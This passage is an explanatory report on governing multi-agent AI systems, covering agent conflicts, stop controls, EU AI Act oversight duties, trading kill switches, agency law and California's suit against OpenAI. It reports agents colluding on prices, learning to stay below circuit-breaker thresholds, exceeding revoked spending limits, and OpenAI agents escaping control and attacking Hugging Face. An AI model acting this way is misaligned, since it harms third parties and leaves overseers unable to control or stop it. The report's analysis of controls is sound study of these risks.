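Singapore's framework, published by IMDA, has one section on agents' limits and permissions and another on human oversight, but only two sentences on conflict. Those sentences are in a section on systemic and multi-agent risks that IMDA added in version 1.5, which also covers miscoordination, collusion and the uncontrolled spread of agents. Version 1.5 also made the complexity of the system a factor in assessing risk.

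Agents can conflict when, for example, a customer support agent offers refunds to settle complaints quickly and a revenue protection agent blocks refunds above a threshold. Suppose the support agent may offer up to $100, the revenue agent may block anything over $50, and a customer wants $80 back. The support agent has the authority to offer the refund, and the revenue agent has the authority to block it. If the support agent has already promised the money, the company must either pay or break its promise.

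IMDA's sample controls for interactions between agents are to limit shared memory and to use structured messages instead of free text. A structured message would make it clear that one agent has offered $80 and the other has blocked the offer, but the company would still have to decide which agent prevails.

Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) cites the framework's new case studies as examples of how organisations have handled multi-agent systems. In one of them, PwC Singapore uses three agents to draft sections of internal reports and divides responsibility among the owner of the use case, a technology risk team, the developers and the people who review the drafts. An employee can work out from this whom to contact about a bad report, but the division of responsibility doesn't specify which agent's version to use when they conflict.

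In another case study, a blockchain company called Stability Solutions runs 26 agents across almost all of its functions. If its engineers plan an upgrade, the system alerts them to marketing activities that the upgrade might disrupt. The agents detect the clash and people decide what to do, which works as long as there are few clashes.

The six agencies come closer to a rule when they recommend that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a human also approve those with high stakes. This recommendation appears in a list about third-party components, though it would be just as useful for a company's own agents. The agencies don't say what should happen when the agents disagree. If three agents must all approve an order, and each independently rejects 5 per cent of good orders, about 14 per cent of good orders will stall. The company then needs a deadline and a default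 decision for these orders. Requiring three approvals also adds little if all three agents make the same errors.

Reid and colleagues give disputes more attention, but mainly disputes between organisations. Within a single organisation, they examine misunderstandings between cooperating agents and errors that spread from one agent to another. They consider opposed goals only when several organisations take part, although a company's own sourcing and compliance agents can have them too. However, they count any unit with its own governing authority as an organisation, even a team, so two departments with separate budgets could use Reid and colleagues' dispute clauses inside one company.

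These documents give less attention to conflict resolution within a company than to access limits and human oversight, but those measures can also settle some conflicts. If the company lowers the support agent's limit to $50, the clash over refunds disappears, because the company has in effect decided that the revenue agent prevails. A human who must approve a purchase can also act as an arbiter. Conflicts may also get little space because they are still uncommon, since few organisations connected their agents on purpose in mid-2026.

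But access limits can't settle a conflict between two agents that are both entitled to the same thing. For example, least privilege doesn't determine whether the remaining money should go to the chairs or the monitors.

By contrast, IMDA does suggest measures for human oversight. Version 1.5 added advice to track how often people override an agent and how quickly they respond, which would have exposed the hasty reviews in Subbarayalu's example. A company could similarly track how many conflicts it had, how long they lasted and how many ended in the default.

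### Stopping when in doubt

IMDA recommends deciding in advance how to respond to each type of alert. A minor one can wait for a scheduled review, a serious one may pause the agent until a person has assessed it, and a catastrophic malfunction calls for termination and a fallback. The framework also includes a working example from Cyber Sierra, whose agent fills in security questionnaires. A language model and a set of automatic measures both check each answer. If the agent hasn't passed both checks within three attempts, the software ends the run.

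IMDA suggests refusing an action by default when human supervisors are unreachable. This is sensible for an irreversible payment, but it can be expensive for a purchase that the company could cancel. For example, waiting cost more on average than ordering when the offer for the chairs was about to lapse. A company can follow the advice and still save the difference if the office manager approves a rule for such cases beforehand, because the agent then has approval when it places the order.

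The six agencies want agents to stop and consult a human in uncertain scenarios. That works only if a person or system recognises the uncertainty, and the agencies note that developers typically don't train language models to identify when a question is beyond their knowledge. It is therefore safer to stop an agent based on conditions the harness can check, such as a changed account number or a missing approval, than to rely on the agent to recognise its own uncertainty.

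In the same list, the agencies recommend that agents keep some functions running when others fail. The two recommendations can conflict. If the compliance agent crashes, the sourcing agents could keep collecting quotes without harm, but they shouldn't keep ordering. A company that adopts both recommendations needs a list of which functions depend on which others.

### When the supplier has agents too

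Reid and colleagues sort systems by the rules that all the interacting agents share. Under singular governance, one organisation runs every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations accept common rules, either by agreement among themselves or as a condition of using a marketplace. In open environments, an agent may meet others that share no rules with it. For purchasing, the difference looks like this:

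| | Singular | Federated | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can limit an agent? | The company | Its own company; the shared rules can add limits | Only its own company |
| Who can settle a dispute? | The company | The arbitrator or marketplace that the rules name | The companies themselves, or a court |
| Who can order a stop? | The company | Its own company; a marketplace can also suspend it | Only its own company |

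The federated case is close to existing practice. Reid and colleagues report that agents from Pactum negotiate with suppliers for the retailer Walmart, within limits that Walmart sets. The suppliers are still represented by people, so the paper's account of two companies' agents negotiating with each other is mostly a forecast.

They illustrate it with a company that buys server hardware in an online marketplace. The company authorises its agent to spend up to $20,000. During several days of negotiation, a manager realises the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it in the company's system. But the agent checked its limit only at the start, and closes a deal above the new limit. The company can't undo the deal on its own authority, so it has to use the marketplace's dispute process.

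The easiest remedy is for the buyer's software to check the limit again just before the buyer's agent commits. The supplier's agent cannot notice the mistake, because the limit is in the buyer's records. Shared rules could let the supplier's agent ask whether the buyer is authorised to make this purchase and receive only a yes or a no. Revealing the limit itself would weaken the buyer's position, since a supplier that knows the buyer can spend $20,000 has less reason to accept $14,000.

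A last-moment check may still miss a revocation. Bucci and Lu point out that a principal may withdraw authority just as an agent uses it, and that no design can eliminate this race. If the office manager revokes a grant at 14:00:00 and the supplier receives the order a second later, the two companies must already have agreed whether the order stands. One workable rule is that an order stands unless the supplier received notice of the revocation first. This gives the buyer a reason to send the notice quickly and protects a supplier that acted in good faith.

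A cancellation period would also help. Suppose one order in 100 is a mistake, and cancelling a $14,000 order after the supplier has started work costs 20 per cent, or $2,800. Mistakes then cost an average of $28 per order. If the supplier waits a day before starting and the buyer notices half of its mistakes in that time, the delay saves $14 per order. The delay is worthwhile if it costs the two companies less than $14 per order in total, though it probably costs more for urgent goods.

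The companies also need to use words in the same way. Reid and colleagues warn that agents can exchange well-formed messages and still interpret a field such as "deadline" differently. If the supplier's agent takes "delivery on Thursday" to mean that the chairs leave the warehouse that day, the chairs will miss their slot at the loading bay. Each agent acted on its own interpretation of the agreement, so an arbitrator would need a shared definition to decide who is at fault.

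The arbitrator would need records from both sides to establish what happened. Reid and colleagues describe an arrangement in which each company signs the record of its own agents' actions, and a shared log makes later changes detectable. The signature prevents the company from presenting a different version later, but it doesn't prove that the record is accurate.

Stops are harder to share, because when the finance manager shuts down the purchasing system, the supplier's agents carry on and open offers still stand. Under the shared rules, an authenticated stop notice could withdraw every offer not yet accepted. Without authentication, a competitor could withdraw the company's offers by sending a false notice. A marketplace can also use circuit breakers, which automatically slow or pause trading when a measure such as the rate of price changes crosses a threshold. It should keep the exact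 threshold secret, because agents might otherwise learn to stay just below it.

In an open environment, the buyer can't rely on any of this. No widely trusted body issues identities to agents, so a supplier's agent that cheats can return under another name. Reputation scores are easy to fake for the same reason. On Moltbook, a social network for agents, security researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 people, roughly 90 agents each. If a supplier's score depended on how many agents recommended it, one person could provide dozens of recommendations.

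A company can still limit the damage. Reid and colleagues suggest that it treat unknown agents as untrustworthy and set rules for which ones its own agents may deal with, and for how much. The office could let its agents spend at most $300 with an unknown supplier and pay only after the goods arrive. A stop across several platforms is not yet possible. No operator can order one alone, and it is unclear whether an operator that interrupted everyone's business would have legal protection.

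### Detailed rules or freedom to design?

The best argument for detailed rules is that some problems don't hurt the company that causes them. If sellers' pricing agents settle on high prices without being told to, the sellers profit and their customers pay more. If many buyers' agents overload a supplier's quoting service, a buyer that restrains its own agents gets fewer quotes without fixing the overload. Reid and colleagues therefore think voluntary restraint fails here and shared rules have to bind everyone.

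Detailed rules also help companies work together. Without them, two companies can fail to trade because each chose a different but reasonable meaning for "delivery", and the makers of agents may adopt incompatible identity standards. Within a company, a detailed framework can serve as a checklist. A small firm that reads only two sentences about conflict is unlikely to conclude that it needs a precedence rule, a deadline and a default.

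The argument for leaving the design to deployers is that the right design depends heavily on the work. Cursor could tolerate collisions between coding agents, but similar collisions would be costly in a purchasing system. Reid and colleagues decline to prescribe controls because the same failure may be trivial in one system and ruinous in another.

Dayos, which sells software for automating office work, is an example of a deployer using that freedom. In a case study for IMDA, the company says it scored every kind of IT request by how much harm a mistake would do, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether a human could realistically review it. An agent now handles 60 per cent of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30 per cent it proposes a repair that an engineer must approve, and it doesn't work on the remaining 10 per cent. A general rule could hardly have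 divided the requests this way. But Dayos reports what it saved in licence fees, not how often the agent was wrong, so readers can't tell whether it divided them well.

Detailed rules also age quickly. Singapore revised its voluntary framework after less than four months, and a law would be harder to change. If a rule required several agents to approve every order, companies might keep paying for copies of one model to agree with each other long after better checks existed. There is also little evidence to base such rules on. None of these documents reports testing whether companies that follow it have fewer failures.

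Rules between companies need detail, because neither company can decide alone what a shared message means or how long a cancellation period lasts. Within a company, a framework could let the deployer choose its own rules but require it to write down which agent prevails in each foreseeable conflict, what happens if nobody decides in time, and who may stop and restart the system. An auditor could then stage a conflict, such as a compliance refusal that arrives after the order has gone out, and check whether the agents follow the written rules.

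## What does binding law require?

The EU's AI Act will require that people be able to interrupt certain AI systems. Financial regulators have required limits on automated trading for years, and contract law determines who pays when an agent makes a deal it had no authority to make. None of these laws determines which of a company's own agents prevails when they disagree, so the company has to decide.

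### Oversight under the AI Act

The AI Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the rules for AI systems apply to them, but describes the Commission's thinking on agents as "only preliminary". The strictest rules cover high-risk systems. These include safety components of certain products, as well as systems used for purposes listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants or judging creditworthiness. Annex III doesn't list buying office chairs, but an agent that hires a barista, as Andon Labs' did, would be high-risk in the EU.

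Whether a system is high-risk depends on the purpose intended by its provider, the company that puts it on the market or into service under its own name. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system may count as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost any task. Excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service isn't enough if the sales material promotes them. A deployer, a company that uses the system, can become a provider by changing the system's purpose. If the office manager had the purchasing agents shortlist job applicants, the company could take on all the duties of a provider.

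Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when they are relying on it too readily, and override or reverse its output. They must also be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. The safe-state requirement is hard to meet with agents, because ending every program can still leave offers open and payments uncertain.

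Under Article 26, a deployer must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If it has reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. The Act doesn't require a person to approve every action. But reviewers who have 22 seconds for each message, like those in Subbarayalu's example, may lack the support that Article 26 requires, even if they have the authority.

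Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that high-risk agents can't currently comply if their behaviour drifts after deployment in ways the provider can't trace. They also recommend enforcing an agent's privileges outside the model. They are independent specialists, and no regulator has confirmed their reading.

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and a year later for AI in regulated products. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, citing late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had since published only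 one of the standards, on quality management. A company that wants to build a compliant stop button therefore has no official standard to follow.

Since 2 August 2026, people who deal directly with an AI system must generally be able to tell that it is one. This duty already covers ordinary purchasing agents, such as a sourcing agent that writes to a supplier's sales staff.

### One system or several?

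According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's draft guidelines extend high-risk classification to interconnected agents that coordinate linked actions, if those actions serve a high-risk purpose. A company would therefore not avoid this classification by splitting recruitment among an agent that reads applications, one that scores them and one that writes the rejections, and then arguing that none of them selects anyone.

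The duty to provide a stop should therefore also cover the whole group of agents. A button that halted the orchestrator but left its sub-agents scoring applicants wouldn't be enough. But the guidelines are a draft, and even the final version wouldn't be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The law is less clear when the agents belong to different companies. Suppose an employer's recruitment agent asks a testing company's agent to assess each applicant. Together the agents serve a high-risk purpose, but each provider may have intended something different, and neither can stop the other's agent. Nugteren's *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems* concentrates on such cases because no single company can see everything that happens in them.

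### Limits on automated trading

Trading programs owned by rival firms were interacting long before language models existed, and the rules governing them are much more specific. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted the market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, in 2010 to cover brokers with direct access to an exchange. The EU's technical standard on algorithmic trading, Delegated Regulation 2017/589, dates from 2017.

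Both require software to check orders before they leave the firm. The table shows the main checks in the EU standard, with invented equivalents for the purchasing system:

| Check | Trading | Purchasing |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Block orders too far from a reference price | Block chairs at more than $300 each |
| Size | Limit the value and volume of each order | At most $2,500 and 20 chairs |
| Messages | Limit how many messages go to the exchange | At most 30 messages a day to one supplier |
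| Repetition | Switch a strategy off after a set number of repeats, until a designated person turns it on again | Do the same after three identical orders |
| Exposure | Count orders as soon as the firm sends them | Count open orders against the budget |

The US rule similarly requires controls against orders with the wrong price or size, duplicate orders, and orders that would put the firm over a preset capital limit.

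Under the EU standard, a firm must also have a "kill functionality", which can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every exchange it uses. To cancel only some orders, the firm must know which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each one. The firm stays responsible for its compliance even if it bought the software. The US rule requires the broker to keep direct and exclusive control of its main risk controls, so it can't rely on a customer's own limits alone. The broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply.

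### How Knight Capital lost $460 million

In 2012, Knight Capital, an American broker, had such limits but nothing that enforced them, according to the SEC's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). The order settled the case, and Knight neither admitted nor denied most of the findings.

Knight's order router split "parent" orders into "child" orders and sent those to the market. In late July, a technician installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth. The new code reused a switch that had once turned on a function called Power Peg, and on the eighth server the switch still turned it on. Power Peg had originally stopped sending child orders once the parent order was filled. But in 2005, Knight had moved the counter that triggered this stop, and it hadn't tested the function again.

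Between 8:01 a.m. and the market's opening at 9:30 on 1 August, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Over about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into millions of child orders and more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Another part of Knight's system had detected that the customer orders were complete, but the router never received this information.

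When the orders stopped, Knight held unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold without owning them. It eventually lost more than $460 million, or over $10 million for each minute of trading.

The positions built up in an account with a $2 million limit. If they grew at a steady rate, they passed that limit in less than a second, but Knight hadn't linked the limit to any software that could block orders. Knight's main monitoring tool depended on a person watching the screen. The tool didn't display the limits, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

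Knight's staff then tried to find the fault while the router was still connected to the market. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which made those servers run Power Peg too. The SEC found that Knight lacked the clear guidance it needed on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. A kill function would have helped only if someone had used it early, because cancelling open orders doesn't reverse completed trades.

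Knight paid $12 million to settle the charges. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under the market access rule. The penalty was less than 3 per cent of what the fault had cost the company.

### Stops that a third party controls

An exchange can also stop trading for everyone. American exchanges halt all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, and again at 13 per cent. Neither halt applies near the end of the day. A fall of 20 per cent ends trading until the next day. The 7 per cent halt took effect four times in March 2020. EU law likewise requires trading venues to be able to halt or restrict trading when prices move sharply in a short time.

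A market-wide halt doesn't depend on a faulty program detecting its own fault or on the program's owner agreeing to stop, and the exchange doesn't need to know whose program caused the trouble. But the halt also interrupts firms that did nothing wrong, and only movements in an index trigger it. No such halt interrupted Knight, although its trades helped move the prices of 37 stocks by more than 10 per cent. Its router was buying some stocks and selling others, so the effects would partly cancel out in an index.

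Much of this regime carries over to language-model agents within one company. The harness can check every order, count open commitments, switch off an agent that repeats itself and record who is responsible for each action. A written rule on when to disconnect would be as useful to the company as to a broker.

Other parts depend on the exchange. A price check needs a reference price, which an exchange publishes for every share but nobody publishes for a custom-made desk. Cancelling every order is quick when they are all on an exchange that accepts a standard cancellation message. A company that has ordered from a dozen suppliers has to follow a dozen procedures, and some suppliers will charge a fee or refuse. The exchange can impose a halt because every order passes through it, and brokers can act as gatekeepers because their customers can't trade there without them. Purchasing from suppliers'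 websites has no such control point, because anyone can direct an agent to one. An online marketplace could provide most of what is missing, but only for deals made on it.

### Who is bound when an agent exceeds its authority?

Agency law governs people (agents) who act for others (principals). The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, defines two kinds of authority, either of which is enough to bind the principal. An agent has actual authority if it reasonably believes, from what the principal has communicated to it, that the principal wants it to act. It has apparent authority if someone dealing with the agent reasonably believes it is authorised because of something the principal said or did.

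If the sourcing agent were a human employee, the rules would probably work out like this:

| Situation | Is the company bound? |
|---|---|
| The agent orders chairs for $2,150, within its $2,500 limit | Yes, by actual authority |
| It orders desks for $4,000, and the company has told the supplier that this account may order up to $10,000 | Yes, by apparent authority |
| It orders the same desks, but the supplier has seen the $2,500 limit | No, because the supplier couldn't reasonably believe the order was authorised |
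| A stranger claims to buy for the company, which did nothing to suggest this | No |
| The company learns of an unauthorised order and decides to keep the desks | Yes, because it has ratified the order |

In the second row, the company pays for the desks even though the agent broke its instructions. An internal limit protects the company against its own agent only if the harness enforces it or the supplier knows about it.

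Only a person or organisation can be an agent in this legal sense, so the *Restatement* treats a computer program, such as an AI agent, as a tool of whoever uses it. The company can still be bound by the contract, because under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted, programs can form a contract even if no human knew about or reviewed what they did. A court could therefore skip the question of authority and ask what the supplier could reasonably conclude from the company's conduct, which would lead to the same answer in most of the cases above.

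Contracts made by software are harder to judge when they involve a mistake. In 2017, a fault at Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, left its market without normal prices. A program run by the trading firm B2C2 sold ether for about 10 bitcoin each, roughly 250 times the usual price, to customers whose purchases Quoine's software had triggered automatically. Quoine reversed the trades. B2C2 sued, and Singapore's Court of Appeal ruled for it in 2020. To decide whether B2C2 had knowingly exploited a mistake, the majority looked at what its programmer knew when he wrote the program, because the program could only do what he had written. He hadn't known of any mistake, so the contracts stood.

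That reasoning fits language models poorly, since nobody writes the rule that leads a model to make a particular offer. A court would have to consider someone else's knowledge, perhaps that of the employee who instructed the agent or the manager who was meant to supervise it.

A company may also have to pay for false statements that don't form a contract. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal heard a case in which Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. The airline argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and awarded the passenger C$650.88 in damages. The tribunal handles small claims and its decisions don't bind other courts, but the insurer whose agent confirmed a non-existent rider would have little reason to expect a better result.

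A human who claims authority he doesn't have can be personally liable to the other party. A supplier loses that remedy when it deals with an AI agent, which has nothing to pay with, so the supplier may bear the whole loss if the buyer isn't bound. Suppliers therefore have a reason to ask the buyer to confirm that an order is authorised before they ship it.

### California's case against OpenAI

Contract law doesn't help a company harmed by agents it never dealt with. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its agents' July attack on Hugging Face. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC as defendants. The state claims that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law and created a public nuisance by endangering the public.

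OpenAI acknowledged the break-in in August. The state also alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs, monitored its experiments inadequately and misled the public about its safety practices. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. These remain allegations until a court rules on them or OpenAI admits them.

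OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit singles out the company for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. He also said that OpenAI has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

The state wants court orders that would change how OpenAI works, any profits from the alleged violations, and penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. The total penalty depends on what counts as a violation. Two defendants would owe $400,000, a trivial amount for OpenAI, if each of 80 incidents counted, but $5 billion if each of a million people who read a misleading statement counted.

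California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most capable models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use internally. These developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. Loss of control of a model counts as such an incident only if it causes death or injury, though some cases of a model deceiving its developer count separately. California's Assembly Bill 316 prevents a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending itself by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The company can still argue that the system didn't cause the harm.

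Neither law requires a developer to be able to shut its models down. Senate Bill 1047 would have required this for the most expensive models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. If the state wins, the court could order OpenAI to adopt a shutdown control, but the order would bind only OpenAI.
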